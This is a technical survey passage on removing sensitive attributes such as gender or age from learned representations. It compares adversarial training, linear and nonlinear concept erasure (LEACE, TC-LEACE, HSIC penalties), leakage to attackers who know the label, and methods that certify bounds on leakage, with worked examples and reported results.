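Even the strongest of four attackers gives only a lower limit on leakage, and that limit depends on the attackers' training data as well as their type. The four attackers were trained on one collection of photographs and tested on people from another. When the researchers trained attackers on half of the people in the test collection and tested them on the rest, leakage rose. For ethnicity, where chance is 25%, it rose from 36.2% to 53.4% in one setting of *TEMPER*. For gender, it rose from 51.7% to 53.6%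 in a setting that had looked close to chance.

### Linear guardedness

For some model classes, a designer can calculate the answer without an adversary. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, does this for linear attackers. R guards S against a class of attackers if none of them can achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction. R linearly guards S if this holds for every attacker that computes a weighted sum of R's components plus a constant, under any loss that is convex in that sum, such as log loss.

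This condition holds exactly when R has the same average in every group, which means that every component of R has zero covariance with S. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that an attacker's average loss within a group is at least the loss it would have if everyone in that group had the group's average score. If all the groups share one average, the attacker could give everyone that score and do at least as well, so it gains nothing from R. Conversely, if the averages differ, an attacker can lower its log loss below that of the constant prediction by tilting its score slightly towards the group with the higher average.

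Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, edits a finished representation to meet this condition. For two groups, the formula is

R′ = R − c × [b·(R − μ)] / (b·c),

where μ is the average of R, c lists the covariances of R's components with S, and b holds the coefficients of a least-squares regression of S on R. The term b·(R − μ) is the regression's prediction of S, measured from its average. Subtracting the right multiple of c makes the covariance with S exactly zero, since c − c × (b·c)/(b·c) = 0. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes R the least in mean squared distance. The calculation takes one step and has no lag. The class gap, however, remains.

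A small example shows how large the gap between attacker classes can be. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and R is −1 or 1 for people with S = 0 and −2 or 2 for people with S = 1, with both signs equally likely. Both groups average zero, so LEACE leaves R unchanged. A logistic regression can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, while an attacker that uses the absolute value of R recovers S every time. The guarantee also doesn't cover some linear rules. Guessing S = 1 whenever R is above 1.5 is right 75% of the time, which is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss.

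The researchers behind *TEMPER* measured the gap on real face representations. The figures are balanced accuracies for gender, in percent:

| Attacker | No removal | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.1 | 48.0 |
| Neural network | 95.8 | 96.0 |

LEACE reduced the linear attacker to chance performance, as designed. But that attacker was already weak, and the neural network attacker performed as well as it had without LEACE.

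*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear eraser's protection and the loss of task information it causes are both defined relative to linear predictors. A nonlinear predictor may still be able to use task information that a linear one loses, but this isn't guaranteed.

#### When the eraser sees the attribute

An eraser that also receives each person's true S can achieve zero covariance with an even smaller change to R, because it only has to shift each group so that the averages coincide. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* derives this version and warns that it can increase the information about S that nonlinear attackers can extract.

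The worked population shows how. Take R = Y, which averages 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other. To bring both averages to 0.5, the eraser subtracts 0.3 from everyone with S = 1 and adds 0.3 to everyone else:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| S = 0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The new representation is linearly guarded, but all four values are different. An attacker that learns which value belongs to which group is right every time, up from 80% before the erasure. Ordinary LEACE, which doesn't take S as an input, would turn this R into a constant, hiding S completely but also destroying the task information. Giving the encoder S cannot worsen the best outcome of the full game, but it can worsen the outcome here because the eraser's criterion covers only linear traces of S.

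### Remedies that keep the adversary

Several methods try to stop an encoder from moving S into features the adversary isn't using. *TEMPER* stores the representations from the 256 most recent batches and trains its adversary on a mixture of old and new ones, so that the adversary doesn't forget features it used earlier. This is a sensible response to cycling, but the ablation found little benefit. For gender, the store changed both the leakage and the recognition rate by less than 3 points. For ethnicity, it raised leakage from 27.2% to 28.8% and also raised the recognition rate, so it didn't improve the trade-off between the two.

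Another approach is to train several adversaries and restart one at a time while the others keep penalising the directions they have already learned. PASS, an earlier face recognition method, does this, but in *TEMPER*'s comparison it never brought gender leakage down to 70%. Among the PASS settings that still recognised at least 1% of genuine pairs, the lowest leakage was 91.0%, measured as the share of gender predictions an attacker got right. Elazar and Goldberg had also tried restarting their single adversary every few passes through the data, training it for a while before it influenced the encoder, and adding layers to it. None of these changes improved on their other results.

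Much of *TEMPER*'s success comes from a step without an adversary. Its encoder starts from the leading principal components, the directions in which the face representations vary most. Keeping only 22 of the original 512 dimensions, without using any gender labels, reduced the strongest attacker's balanced accuracy from 96.0% to 58.4%. Adversarial training then reduced it to 52.2%. The adversary therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the total reduction when the encoder keeps 22 dimensions, and 39% when it keeps 42.

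Removing gender information with *TEMPER* until leakage was at most 52.5% reduced the share of genuine pairs recognised from 97.6% to 82.4%. The threshold was set to let through one impostor pair in a thousand. FaRM, the best of the ten earlier methods, recognised 76.7%. It has no adversary either. It spreads out the representations within each group, which makes them less informative about the group.

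### Penalties in place of an adversary

The most active line of work replaces the adversary with a direct measure of dependence between R and S. The usual choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It starts from a similarity score for pairs of people, called a kernel. With two groups, HSIC is proportional to

(average similarity of two people with S = 1) + (average similarity of two people with S = 0) − 2 × (average similarity of one person from each group).

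If the groups have the same distribution of R, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. For a suitable kernel the converse also holds, so a total of zero means that R is independent of group, which protects against every attacker.

In the example with R at ±1 and ±2, a common kernel scores the similarity of two people as exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between their values. Adding the average score within each group and subtracting twice the average between groups gives 0.57 + 0.50 − 0.62 = 0.45, so a penalty on HSIC detects the dependence that LEACE missed. If the similarity score is instead the product of the two values, every average is zero, and HSIC measures only the dependence that a linear attacker could use.

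Earlier kernel erasers, which remove only the linear traces of S among one kernel's features, give much weaker protection. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues erased gender this way in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022). An attacker using the same kernel failed to recover gender, but attackers using other kernels or neural networks succeeded, because changing the kernel or even its settings changes the features.

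Akbari and colleagues penalise HSIC itself in Obliviator, which gradually erases attributes from language-model representations. They compared it with five earlier methods, including one that trains a neural adversary, and scored each by the most accurate of several nonlinear attackers. When they fine-tuned the language model for the task, the attacker against the best earlier method was still 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that always guesses the larger group. With a frozen model and no task labels, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to close to the baseline on all three datasets.

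Its protection relies on the dependence between R and S being smooth, an assumption that Akbari and colleagues state openly. Suppose R is a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, and S is 1 when the last digit is odd. An attacker that reads the last digit recovers S exactly. But neighbouring values belong to different groups, so the kernel above barely distinguishes the groups, and the total is at most 0.0001. A narrower kernel would detect the pattern but make the estimate noisier. Akbari and colleagues also found that the trade-off got worse when the training sample over-represented some combinations of S and Y, which biases the estimate of HSIC.

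#### How far nonlinear erasure has come

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger wrote that the problem remains largely open. They used learned projections to match the groups' distributions of R, partly because a more flexible eraser may also destroy information unrelated to S.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) address that side effect in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their encoder produces R from X, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct X from R and the true S. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between R and S. Because the decoder already has S, the encoder doesn't need to keep S in R, but it has to keep everything else about X.

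They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and R is independent of S, then R preserves as much information about X as any such representation could. In the discrete case the argument is one line:

I(X;R) = H(R) = H(R|S) = H(X|S).

The first equality holds because the encoder computes R from X without randomness, and the second because R and S are independent. The third holds because, once S is known, X and R determine each other. Independence alone prevents any attacker from learning anything about S from R, so the theorem adds that the encoder loses no other information about X.

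The theorem assumes that X consists of S and an independent remainder, both recoverable from X. This assumption fails in the worked population, where X does not determine S. The only representation of X that is independent of S there is a constant, and no decoder can reconstruct X from a constant.

Simai and colleagues report large gains over Obliviator on short biographies, with gender as S and predicting one of 28 professions as the task. Their method, which used no profession labels, was applied to representations from BERT, an older language model. It kept about 74% accuracy on profession when an attacker's accuracy on gender was about 56%, which they describe as roughly chance. At the same level of leakage, Obliviator kept about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

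In some of the other comparisons, gender was not fully erased. On representations from LLaMA, a newer model, the new method kept about 81% accuracy, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator, but the attacker still predicted gender correctly 63% of the time. Simai and colleagues also say that their guarantee applies to representations that meet its conditions and does not show that training produces such representations. For the trained encoders, the evidence that gender has been removed is still that neither the trained attackers nor a statistical test of dependence on new data detected it.

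## Attackers who know something the training adversary did not

The attackers in the last section had better models or training than the adversary, while others have more inputs. An attacker may later learn Y, which a label-blind adversary never sees. For example, a lender eventually finds out who repaid, and anyone who buys representations to train a predictor of Y needs Y for the training records.

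### When the label comes out

In the worked population, an attacker who has only R learns nothing about S from the 70% code. An attacker who also has Y can sort 100 people as follows:

| Y | R | People with S = 1 | People with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |

The two middle rows each contain only one group, so the attacker knows the group of those 30 people with certainty. The encoder flipped their labels, so a mismatch between R and Y reveals the group. Each of the other 70 people belongs to the more likely group with probability 5/7. The remaining uncertainty about S is 0.7 × h(2/7) = 0.604 bits, compared with 0.722 bits for an attacker who has only Y.

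This leak does not show up in guessing accuracy. The attacker is right for 80 people with Y alone, and for 15 + 15 + 25 + 25 = 80 with both Y and R. R makes the attacker certain about 30 people but lowers its confidence about the rest from 80% to 71%, and the two effects cancel.

The version of the code that sends blanks instead of flipped labels, which did better under log loss, is worse here. Everyone with a blank has S = Y, so an attacker who knows Y learns S for 60 people in 100, and the uncertainty about S falls to 0.4 bits. Accuracy is still 80%.

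Conversely, protection against an attacker who knows Y can fail against one who does not. R = Y tells the first attacker nothing new, but the second can read Y from R and guess S correctly 80% of the time. Under conditional independence, R is related to S only through Y, so it cannot reveal more than the 0.278 bits about S that Y reveals. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which a privacy definition that limits what a well-informed attacker learns may leak more to a less informed one.

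*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what a task's label itself reveals. In the paper's face photographs, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male". Someone who agrees to let a service predict the first label may not expect to reveal anything about the second.

### Leakage through the label and leakage beyond it

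In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, published in November 2026, He, Li and colleagues separate these two routes to S. They call inference through the label "imputation" and use "conditional leakage" for what R reveals about S among people with the same label. They measure both with the AUROC, the probability that an attacker's score ranks a randomly chosen person with S = 1 above a randomly chosen person with S = 0, counting ties as half. A useless score gets 0.5 regardless of group sizes.

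Let β be the gap between the groups' base rates, P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0). The best AUROC from the label alone is

1/2 + |β|/2.

In the worked population, β is 0.6, so this ceiling is 0.8. An attacker that uses Y as its score ranks 64% of pairs correctly and 4% incorrectly, and ties the other 32%.

If R is independent of S given Y, no attacker can beat the ceiling, with or without Y. The comparison between two people's scores then depends only on their labels. People with the same label are equally likely to come out either way round. Let A be the probability that someone with Y = 1 outranks someone with Y = 0. The AUROC for S is

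1/2 + β(A − 1/2),

which is furthest from 1/2 when A is 0 or 1. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage. One below it proves nothing. For the 70% code, R alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, far below the ceiling of 0.8, but among people with the same label R ranks S with an AUROC of 0.69.

#### Why one eraser cannot satisfy both conditions

He and colleagues prove that this conflict also affects linear erasers such as LEACE, which gives R the same average in both groups. They call that condition global linear guardedness. The within-label version requires the groups to have the same average R among people with Y = 1 and, separately, among people with Y = 0.

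Take any weighted sum of R's components, and suppose its average depends only on the label: g₁ for people with Y = 1 and g₀ for people with Y = 0. The average in each group is then g₀ plus the group's base rate times (g₁ − g₀), so the groups' averages differ by

β(g₁ − g₀).

Global guardedness requires this to be zero. If the base rates differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer separates the two labels on average. A representation can then satisfy both conditions only by losing its linear information about the task.

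The same argument, applied to the full distribution of R instead of its average, shows that if the label is binary, an R that is informative about Y cannot be both marginally and conditionally independent of S. With three or more label values, the differences between the groups can cancel, so an encoder may be able to keep some task information while satisfying both conditions.

The covariance between R and S shows where the information goes. It is the sum of the average covariance within labels and a part that runs through the label. For the 70% code, with R and S written as 0 or 1, the two parts are

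−0.06 + 0.06 = 0.

The part through the label is positive because people with S = 1 have Y = 1 more often. To cancel it, the code must assign R = 1 less often to people with S = 1 than to others with the same label, and an attacker who knows Y can see that difference. LEACE also forces the sum of the two parts to zero.

### Tests on chest radiographs and photographs

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the covariance between R and S within each label but keeps the covariance that arises through the label. It removes at most two directions, while LEACE removes one. The designer needs both Y and S to fit it, but can then apply it to new people without knowing either.

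He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. S was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. A tube was present in 1,423 images, 1,253 of which also showed a pneumothorax. This gives β ≈ 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.886. They started from representations made by RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. All figures are AUROCs:

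| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker with the diagnosis, within labels | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attacker with the diagnosis, within labels | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear predictor of pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural predictor of pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits here, but an attacker given the diagnosis still ranks patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.771. In the first audit, a linear attacker trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser gets exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees by construction. In the second, the attacker without the diagnosis gets 0.804, which is below the ceiling, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the representation reveals no more than the diagnosis does.

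The first row would also mislead anyone choosing between the erasers, because it makes TC-LEACE look leakier even though the second row is almost the same for both. The difference in the first row is information about the tube that the diagnosis already reveals.

TC-LEACE reduced the linear predictor's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Most of the loss under LEACE fell on treated patients. With images showing neither a pneumothorax nor a tube as the negatives, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting a pneumothorax with a tube from 0.95 to 0.61, and for detecting one without a tube from 0.89 to 0.81. With TC-LEACE, the AUROC was 0.89 with a tube and 0.85 without. Some of the original performance came from using the tube as a shortcut, but the improvement over LEACE on images without tubes shows that TC-LEACE did more than preserve that shortcut.

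The benefit is mostly for linear predictors, since the neural predictor lost only 0.021 even with LEACE. Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers. The linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE, probably because the eraser had only about 100 images of a tube without a pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues instead fitted the erasers on the representations to be released, the linear attacker's AUROCs within the two labels were 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 for TC-LEACE. So part of LEACE's leak comes from its target and would remain with unlimited data.

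They also tried an earlier method that subtracts the average difference between groups and needs S for every person. It increased a neural attacker's AUROC within each label from 0.877 to 0.944. The correction can reveal a person's group, as it does for the eraser that uses S in the worked population.

#### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The radiographs provide only one value of β. To vary it, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one as Y and the other as S, on representations from four image networks. The base-rate gaps ranged from 0 to 0.684.

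After LEACE, neural attackers given Y still reached average within-label AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900. They did about as well without Y, so these scores mostly reflect LEACE's lack of protection against nonlinear attackers. The linear attackers are a better test of the theorem. On CLIP, one of the networks, a linear attacker given Y reached an AUROC of 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the one-third of pairs with the largest gaps.

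The theory also predicts how much LEACE will hurt prediction. Suppose a linear predictor's scores are normally distributed and separate the two labels equally well in both groups. If β is positive, LEACE shrinks the separation between people with Y = S = 1 and people with Y = S = 0 to 1 − β times its original size. A version of this calculation using only measurements from before the erasure predicted the loss on comparisons between groups with an average error of about 0.003.

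TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of that loss for the most strongly associated third of pairs. It made almost no difference for the middle third and was very slightly worse for the rest. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from the strongly associated pairs, including the single medical one.

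*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained a separate attacker for each task label and found that low linear leakage over the whole population did not generally mean low leakage within labels. On short biographies, most of the erasure methods met the limit on population-wide leakage but still leaked heavily to an attacker that knew the label.

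### What survives unknown side information

A designer can rarely list everything an attacker might learn later. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) develops maximal leakage, a measure that remains valid without such a list. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which R can improve an attacker's chance of guessing any function of the input, so it covers the whole input instead of one attribute. The limit holds even if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing R.

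Liao, Sankar and colleagues (2019) prove in *Robustness of Maximal α-Leakage to Side Information* that side information related to R only through the input cannot increase either maximal α-leakage or the mutual information between R and the input.

The 70% code is consistent with this, even though learning Y raises the information that R gives about S from 0 to 0.118 bits. The encoder's input there is the pair of Y and S, and learning Y lowers the information that R gives about the pair from 0.236 to 0.118 bits. A limit on leakage about S alone can therefore fail when an attacker learns something new, but a limit on leakage about the entire input cannot.

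The theorem also requires the encoder's random choices to stay secret. Liao and colleagues give the example of a one-bit input that is sometimes flipped before release. An attacker who obtains the record of flips can recover the input exactly, even if flips happen half the time and the released bit alone gives no information about the input.

Two releases can combine in the same way, so a guarantee for R does not cover a buyer who joins R to another dataset. Suppose the first release is a fair coin toss for each person, and the second repeats the toss if S = 0 and reverses it if S = 1. Each release is independent of both S and Y, but comparing them reveals S. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that two sets of features can each rule out any equalized odds gap when used alone, yet allow the largest possible gap when used together.

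#### The price of hiding everything else

Limiting leakage about the whole input also limits how useful R can be. Stadler and colleagues asked whether an encoder could reveal the task label and nothing more about any attribute. It can if X determines Y, by setting R = Y. But they prove that it cannot if every label remains possible for every input, as may happen with subjective or noisy labels, unless R carries no information about X.

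They also show how much must leak. If R multiplies the accuracy of guessing Y by some factor, then for some attribute, R multiplies the accuracy of an attacker who already knows Y by essentially the same factor or more. Maximal leakage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they are. Learning Y rules out no input here, so maximal leakage is the same whether or not the attacker knows Y, and it is always at least as large as the gain in predicting Y.

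Their experiments used about 13,000 photographs of faces and 12 attributes. For each task, they found the attribute that leaked most and used gradient reversal to train the encoder to hide it. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case another attribute leaked by a larger factor than the gain in task accuracy.

The theorem does not rule out hiding one chosen attribute, which is the aim of debiasing. The attribute in the theorem may be an obscure function of the input that nobody would want to guess, and Stadler and colleagues accept that a narrower set of attributes might allow a better trade-off. But for a data owner who doesn't know what buyers will look for, success against one adversary is little evidence that other attributes are hidden.

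### Users with a different task

An attacker may also care about a different label. Suppose a second label, Y′, is 1 for half of each group in the worked population, regardless of Y. R = Y satisfies conditional independence given Y. But if a firm hires people with R = 1 for a job described by Y′, it would accept 80% of those with Y′ = 1 in one group and 20% in the other, which is a large equalized odds gap with respect to Y′.

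Lechner and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If R supports perfect predictions of both Y and Y′, anyone can read both labels from it. R is then safe for the first task only if Y′ is independent of S among people with the same Y, and safe for the second only if Y is independent of S among people with the same Y′. Both conditions hold only if the groups have equal base rates for both labels. The proof overlooks an exception where Y′ is always the opposite of Y, but this is harmless because the two tasks are then equivalent.

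Even demographic parity can fail when the applicant pool changes. In the worked population, the 70% code accepts half of each group. If a job is open only to people with Y = 1, the same code accepts 62.5% of applicants with S = 1 and all of those with S = 0. Lechner and colleagues show that for any rule that does not treat everyone alike, some population produces a large parity gap. They conclude that nobody can certify a useful representation as fair without knowing where it will be used.

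#### Ten tasks on health records

These theorems are about guarantees, so a representation may still transfer well in practice. Madras and colleagues tested this on their health insurance data, which cover more than 60,000 patients. The original label Y was whether a patient had a nonzero score on the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next few years, and S was again whether the patient was over 70. There were ten new tasks, each to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular common type of condition.

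The encoder was trained against an adversary that saw R and Y. A decoder was also trained to reconstruct X from R and S, because otherwise the encoder would discard whatever did not help predict the original label, Y. Leaving out the predictor of Y worked better. The encoder was then frozen, and an ordinary network was trained on each new task with no fairness penalty.

The table shows the published equalized odds gaps, averaged over the ten tasks. Each gap is the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates. The last column gives the accuracy of a new network trained to predict S from R, against a baseline of about 74%.

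| How the encoder was trained | Average gap on new tasks | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To predict Y, with no fairness term | 0.244 | 78.7% |
| To predict Y, with a penalty on unfair predictions | 0.232 | 78.4% |
| Against an adversary that saw the predictions and Y | 0.249 | 78.6–78.7% |
| Against an adversary that saw R and Y | 0.158 | 76.1% |

Networks trained directly on the original data had an average gap of 0.261. The adversary that saw R therefore reduced the gap by about 39%, more than the roughly 20% given in the paper's text. It produced the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and close to the smallest on the other three, with only a marginal extra loss of accuracy. A large gap of 0.439 still remained for one type of condition.

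Training against the adversary that saw only the predictions and Y did no better on average than training with no fairness term. Such an adversary penalizes only what reaches the prediction, so an encoder could put its prediction of Y in one component of R and a copy of S in another. If the predictor ignored the second component, the adversary would never detect the copy, but a network trained later on another task could use it. The attacker's accuracy in the table barely changed, which is consistent with this explanation. The encoders also differed in whether they trained to predict Y, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

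Later work gives less reason to rely on transfer. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) kept only four of the transfer tasks that earlier papers had used on the same health records, because the rest did not meet its selection criteria. It found that methods could do well on some labels and badly on others, and argued that researchers should report results for all of them together. In experiments in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, several earlier methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, broke their fairness limits more often on adversarial tasks than on other new tasks, especially when the limits were strict.

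## Limits on leakage that can be proved from finite data

A guarantee needs an upper limit on what the best adversary can do, but a trained attacker gives only a lower estimate. The best adversary's score bounds the parity gap of every classifier built on R, so an upper limit on that score would also cover any classifier that future users build.

Leakage is hard to bound because a finite sample gives only an estimate of any attacker's accuracy, and nobody knows how far that attacker falls short of the best one. More test data reduces the sampling error but not this shortfall.

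### One attacker, many attackers, every attacker

In the earlier example, R is −1 or 1 for people with S = 0 and −2 or 2 for people with S = 1. An auditor fits a logistic regression, which guesses S = 1 whenever R is positive. On 1,000 new people from each group, it is right for 510 of those with S = 1 and 494 of those with S = 0, a balanced accuracy of 50.2%.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, can stray from its expected value. With n = 2,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is

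√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 4,000) = 0.030.

The interval for the balanced accuracy runs from 47.2% to 53.2%, so the logistic regression's parity gap is at most 6.4 points. But an attacker that uses the absolute value of R classifies every subject correctly, so R allows a gap of 100 points. With a hundred times as many test subjects, the interval's margin would fall from 3 points to 0.3, but the interval would still apply only to the logistic regression.

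The margin grows slowly with the number of attackers. For K attackers chosen before the test, the auditor replaces ln(2/0.05) with ln(2K/0.05), which keeps the total chance of error at 5%. The margin for 100 attackers is 4.6 points. If R has only 20 possible values, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) rules for guessing S from R, and a margin of 6.6 points covers them all.

When R is continuous, no finite sample can certify low leakage against every attacker without further assumptions. For example, S could be a fair coin toss independent of R in one population, while in another each value of R has a single value of S, assigned in advance by a fair coin toss. An attacker who knows the assignments in the second population always predicts S correctly. But a finite sample almost never contains the same value of R twice, so samples from the two populations look alike, and a test that nearly always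 passes R in the first population will usually pass it in the second. Every certificate therefore has to restrict R or assume something about the data or the adversary.

### Testing a candidate encoder on held-out data

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* makes an assumption about the adversary. In its method, FRG, the user chooses ε, the largest acceptable parity gap for any prediction from R, and δ, the largest acceptable probability of returning an encoder that exceeds it. FRG reserves part of the training data, a tenth in the experiments, for a final test. It then works in three stages:

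1. *Candidate selection* trains an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs X from R and S. It looks for good reconstruction among encoders that it expects to pass the final test. To predict the result, it runs the same test on its own data, giving the adversary between one and ten training steps for each new version of the encoder.
2. *Adversarial inference* fixes the candidate and trains an adversary to predict S from its representations.
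3. The *fairness test* applies this adversary to the reserved records, pairs people from the two groups, and uses Student's t-test to calculate a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap. The candidate passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

If the candidate fails, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It does not test another candidate on the same records, because with enough attempts a bad encoder would pass by luck.

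Candidate selection reuses its data many times, which can make its confidence interval too narrow, so FRG widens the interval at that stage. On the Adult data with ε = 3.5 points and δ = 1%, inflation factors up to 1.5 never produced a solution, while a factor of 2 always produced one, with a task AUROC of 0.59. At a factor of 2.25, the task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

#### The theorem and its assumption

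By the theorem, if the test's upper limit on the worst parity gap is valid with confidence 1 − δ for every encoder, then FRG returns an encoder that violates ε with probability at most δ. The proof is that FRG can return such an encoder only if the test underestimates that encoder's worst gap, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however candidates are selected, because selection doesn't use the reserved records.

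The probability δ is taken over all runs of the method, and a run that returns nothing counts as a success. A method that returned an encoder in only 5% of runs could therefore satisfy δ = 10% even if every encoder it returned were unfair.

The limit is valid only if the adversary is optimal, meaning that no other function of R has a larger parity gap. The paper proves that, for yes-or-no guesses,

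parity gap = |Cov(guess, S)| / Var(S),

so the optimal adversary is the one whose guesses have the largest covariance with S. FRG approximates it with a network trained to predict S. Anything that network misses is outside the guarantee.

Predicting S accurately also differs from maximising the parity gap, because an accurate adversary may guess the larger group for everyone even when R leaks. This may matter for the Adult data, where the reserved tenth contains about 820 women and so provides at most 820 independent pairs. If R hid sex completely and the adversary guessed each sex half the time, the 90% interval would extend about 4.1 points on either side of zero. Yet the paper reports solutions in at least 90% of runs, with ε as low as 4 points. The adversary's outputs must have varied less than evenly split yes-or-no guesses would, perhaps because it mostly guessed "man".

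#### The experiments

The paper tests FRG on three datasets. S is sex in the Adult data (41,000 people) and the Heritage Health records (55,000), and marital status, in five categories, in Californian census data (195,000). The paper sets δ to 10% and trains every method 20 times at each value of ε, which ranges from 4 to 16 points on the first two datasets and from 16 to 48 on the third. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs, even when the later model was trained to predict S. The six earlier methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less well.

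These checks again rely on trained attackers, and they involve few runs. Observing no violations in 20 runs would rule out only violation rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

A version tested in an appendix does not need an optimal adversary. It uses Gupta and colleagues' bound, which shows that low leakage in bits implies a small parity gap. For ε = 20 points on the Adult data, leakage must stay below 0.0064 bits. Because leakage about S alone is hard to compute, the method caps everything R reveals about X and S, which is a larger quantity. R can then carry at most 0.0064 bits about income as well, which explains why the method's predictions were poor and its parity gap was close to zero. Removing the unnecessary factor of two in Gupta's bound would raise the cap to only 0.026 bits.

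### Making the best adversary computable

Restricting the encoder or the population can make it possible to calculate the best adversary instead of training one.

#### A fixed number of cells

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, use a decision tree as the encoder. The tree sorts people into a limited number of cells according to X, and everyone in a cell gets the same R. Its training favours cells in which most people have the same label but the groups are evenly mixed. The best adversary guesses whichever group is over-represented in a cell, so its balanced accuracy is

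Σ P(c) × max[P(S = 0|c) / 2P(S = 0), P(S = 1|c) / 2P(S = 1)],

where c runs over the cells. Counting people gives an estimate of every term. The certificate replaces these estimates with upper confidence limits and divides a 5% chance of error among them:

- 0.5% for the overall group shares, from the training data;
- 4%, divided among the cells, for the mix of groups in each cell, from validation data that the tree has not seen;
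- 0.5% for the average over cells, from a third set of records.

The limits on shares are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution, and the limit on the average comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the resulting limit on balanced accuracy is b, Madras and colleagues' bound limits every classifier's parity gap to 2b − 1. The only assumption is that the records are independent draws from the population in which the encoder will be used.

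More cells make the certificate looser. Suppose the groups are equal in size and there are 20 cells, each with 1,000 validation records split evenly between the groups. The upper limit on each group's share of a cell must hold with 99.9% confidence, so it is about 55%. The certified gap is about 10 points, although the sample shows no gap. With 100 records per cell, the certified gap is about 30 points. The calculation is pessimistic because it allows for a large error in every cell at once. Applying the earlier margin for all 2²⁰ guessing rules to the 20,000 records in the first case would certify a gap of about 4 points.

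Jovanović and colleagues' ablation shows the same effect. In the table, the measured gap comes from one classifier trained for the task. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Maximum number of cells | Task accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 80.5 | 4.9 | 19.1 |

A classifier trained to discriminate could have a larger gap than the measured one, so not all of the difference between the last two columns is slack. On the Heritage Health records, where S is whether a patient was over 60, one classifier had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 39.1.

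Strict certificates can substantially reduce accuracy. On one new task from the health records, accuracy was 74.4% with an encoder whose certified gap was 55 points and 69.5% with one whose certified gap was 12 points. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* reports that FARE's certificates were often several times the target ε, while FRG met the chosen ε directly. The comparison favours FRG partly because FRG's limit assumes that its adversary is optimal, whereas FARE's does not.

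#### Invertible encoders

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, allow continuous representations but require the encoder to be invertible. They use a separate function fₛ for each group, so the encoder needs S for every new person. Each function is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible steps whose stretching of space is easy to calculate. If pₛ is the density of X in group s, the density of R in that group is

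pₛ(fₛ⁻¹(r)) × |det ∂fₛ⁻¹/∂r|.

The best adversary computes the density of the observed R in both groups and guesses the group where it is higher. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of R. To estimate Δ, the designer samples from the densities and applies the best adversary to the samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 22,000 samples from each group ensure that the estimate is no more than 2 points too low, with 95% confidence. A computer can generate as many samples as necessary.

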